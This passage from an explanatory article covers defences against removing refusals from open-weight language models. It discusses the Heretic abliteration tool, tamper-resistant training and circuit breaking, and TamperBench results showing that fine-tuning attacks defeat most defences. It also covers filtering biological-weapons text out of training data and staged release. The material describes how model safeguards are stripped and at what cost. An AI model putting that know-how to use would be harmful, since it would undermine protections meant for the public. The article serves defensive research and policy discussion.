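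Removing the tool or the altered models would make them harder to find, which might stop a curious beginner. It would do less to stop people who already have copies, and Weidmann had been working on ways to keep Heretic available if hubs began to take down abliterated models. A host that sells access to altered models can better control their use because it can check customers' identities and screen their requests. Abliteration.ai lets customers set their own limits through a moderation layer and says it is working on preventing violence, but it did not yet have robust identity checks when SC Media described it.

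### Training a model to resist tampering

Any defence against abliteration has to be in the weights before release. One approach, tamper-resistant training, tries to make refusals harder to remove. During training, the software typically makes the kind of change an attacker might make, checks whether harmful behaviour returns, and adjusts the weights so that it returns less easily. A related approach, circuit breaking, trains the model so that harmful material no longer produces its usual pattern of internal activity.

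Researchers often measure resistance in fine-tuning steps. In each step, an attacker shows the model a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly. Casper and colleagues note that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands of steps or examples, but that the best defences have lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tried to make such comparisons fairer. The researchers attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, including fine-tuning on harmful data, fine-tuning on harmless data and changing a model's internal activity while it runs. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences. For each combination of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 configurations and kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a general-knowledge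 exam by more than 10%.

That limit matters because an attack can severely damage a model's abilities while removing its refusals. In one unrestricted test, Qwen3-8B's exam score fell from 59% to 18%. A model this damaged may agree to every request but give little practical help.

The harm score ran from 0 to 1 and reflected whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The table compares the official Llama 3 8B chat model with two of the defended versions.

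| Version | Worst harm score after tampering | General-knowledge score before tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Official chat model | 0.88 | About 45% |
| With CRL, an extension of circuit breaking | 0.87 | About 45% |
| With TAR, which trains against simulated tampering | 0.76 | About 18% |

TAR gave the most protection of the five, but the model lost more than half of its exam score, so few people would choose it. Most of the loss came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format. Another defended version, ReFAT, was trained against the simulated removal of refusals, which is close to what abliteration does, but attackers could still fine-tune it instead. A defence therefore has to hold against every common way of changing the weights, because attackers can use whichever one works.

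Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Size offered no protection in smaller trials of larger models, where Llama 3 70B reached 0.93 after harmful fine-tuning, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version.

The defences did better against weak attacks. When Hossain and colleagues limited an attacker to 64 steps and made only 2% of the training data harmful, a carefully adjusted defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. CRL also reduced the average damage done by harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. These results have little bearing on Heretic's users, who want the refusals gone, but are more promising for the many people who unintentionally weaken a model's refusals when they make derivatives.

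### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that removing a model's refusals exposes less of it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report the strongest results in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological weapons.

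Their filter first searched each document for terms from a list, and more than 90% of documents contained too few to need further review. In the strictest version, the researchers removed all the rest, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. In a more selective version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final phase and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

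The researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions as a proxy for knowledge of dangerous biology. The questions contain no real weapons instructions. A model could get 46% of them right just by choosing the longest answer, so the researchers removed questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone, and also ran a version without the choices. The filtered models did much worse than the ordinary one on dangerous biology and about as well on other subjects.

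The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing biology through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking. Abliteration should have even less effect, because it removes refusals and adds no knowledge.

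The attack's ten thousand steps took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per chip. Casper and colleagues warn that even attacks of thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars, and they aren't sure that finding suitable training text would hold an attacker back.

The defence weakened much more when the models were given the information directly. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing each answer. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but an attack that combined fine-tuning with the supplied text defeated every defence they tried. Someone who has the right document could read it without a model, so the filter may still remove much of the help a beginner would get. Casper and colleagues say they know of no direct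 test of whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a field is worse at finding and using such documents than one that has it.

Results outside the laboratory are less clear. OpenAI filtered some dangerous material out of the training data for its gpt-oss models, but Casper and colleagues cite a study that found this filtering ineffective. They suggest that the details of a filter may matter a lot, and developers rarely say how much they removed. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that a model that has never seen dangerous material may be too "naive" to notice that someone is using it maliciously. O'Brien's experiments don't settle this because the models were not chatbots.

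Filtering training data suits biology because much of the danger lies in specialised facts that a model doesn't need to write letters, summarise contracts or pass most exams. It works less well for general tendencies, such as toxic language or compliance with harmful requests, because these don't depend on one body of knowledge.

Filtering is harder for cyber security than for biology because attackers and defenders need nearly the same skills. A model that can find a bug to fix it can also find one to exploit, and both abilities draw on the general understanding of code that makes a model useful to programmers. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering could separate them. A filtered model can also still use information supplied in the prompt. This is likely to matter more in cyber security, since a biology filter can leave out the key facts, while a cyberattacker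 normally gives the model the target's code, which may contain the most important ones.

For these subjects, a developer can still learn more before giving up control. Casper and colleagues describe staged release, in which the developer first offers a model through its own service or to a limited group, watches for unexpected uses and improves the safeguards before publishing the weights. During that period, the developer can receive jailbreak reports and change every copy, as the developer of a closed model can. The published model may resist more jailbreaks, but anyone who downloads it can still remove its refusals.
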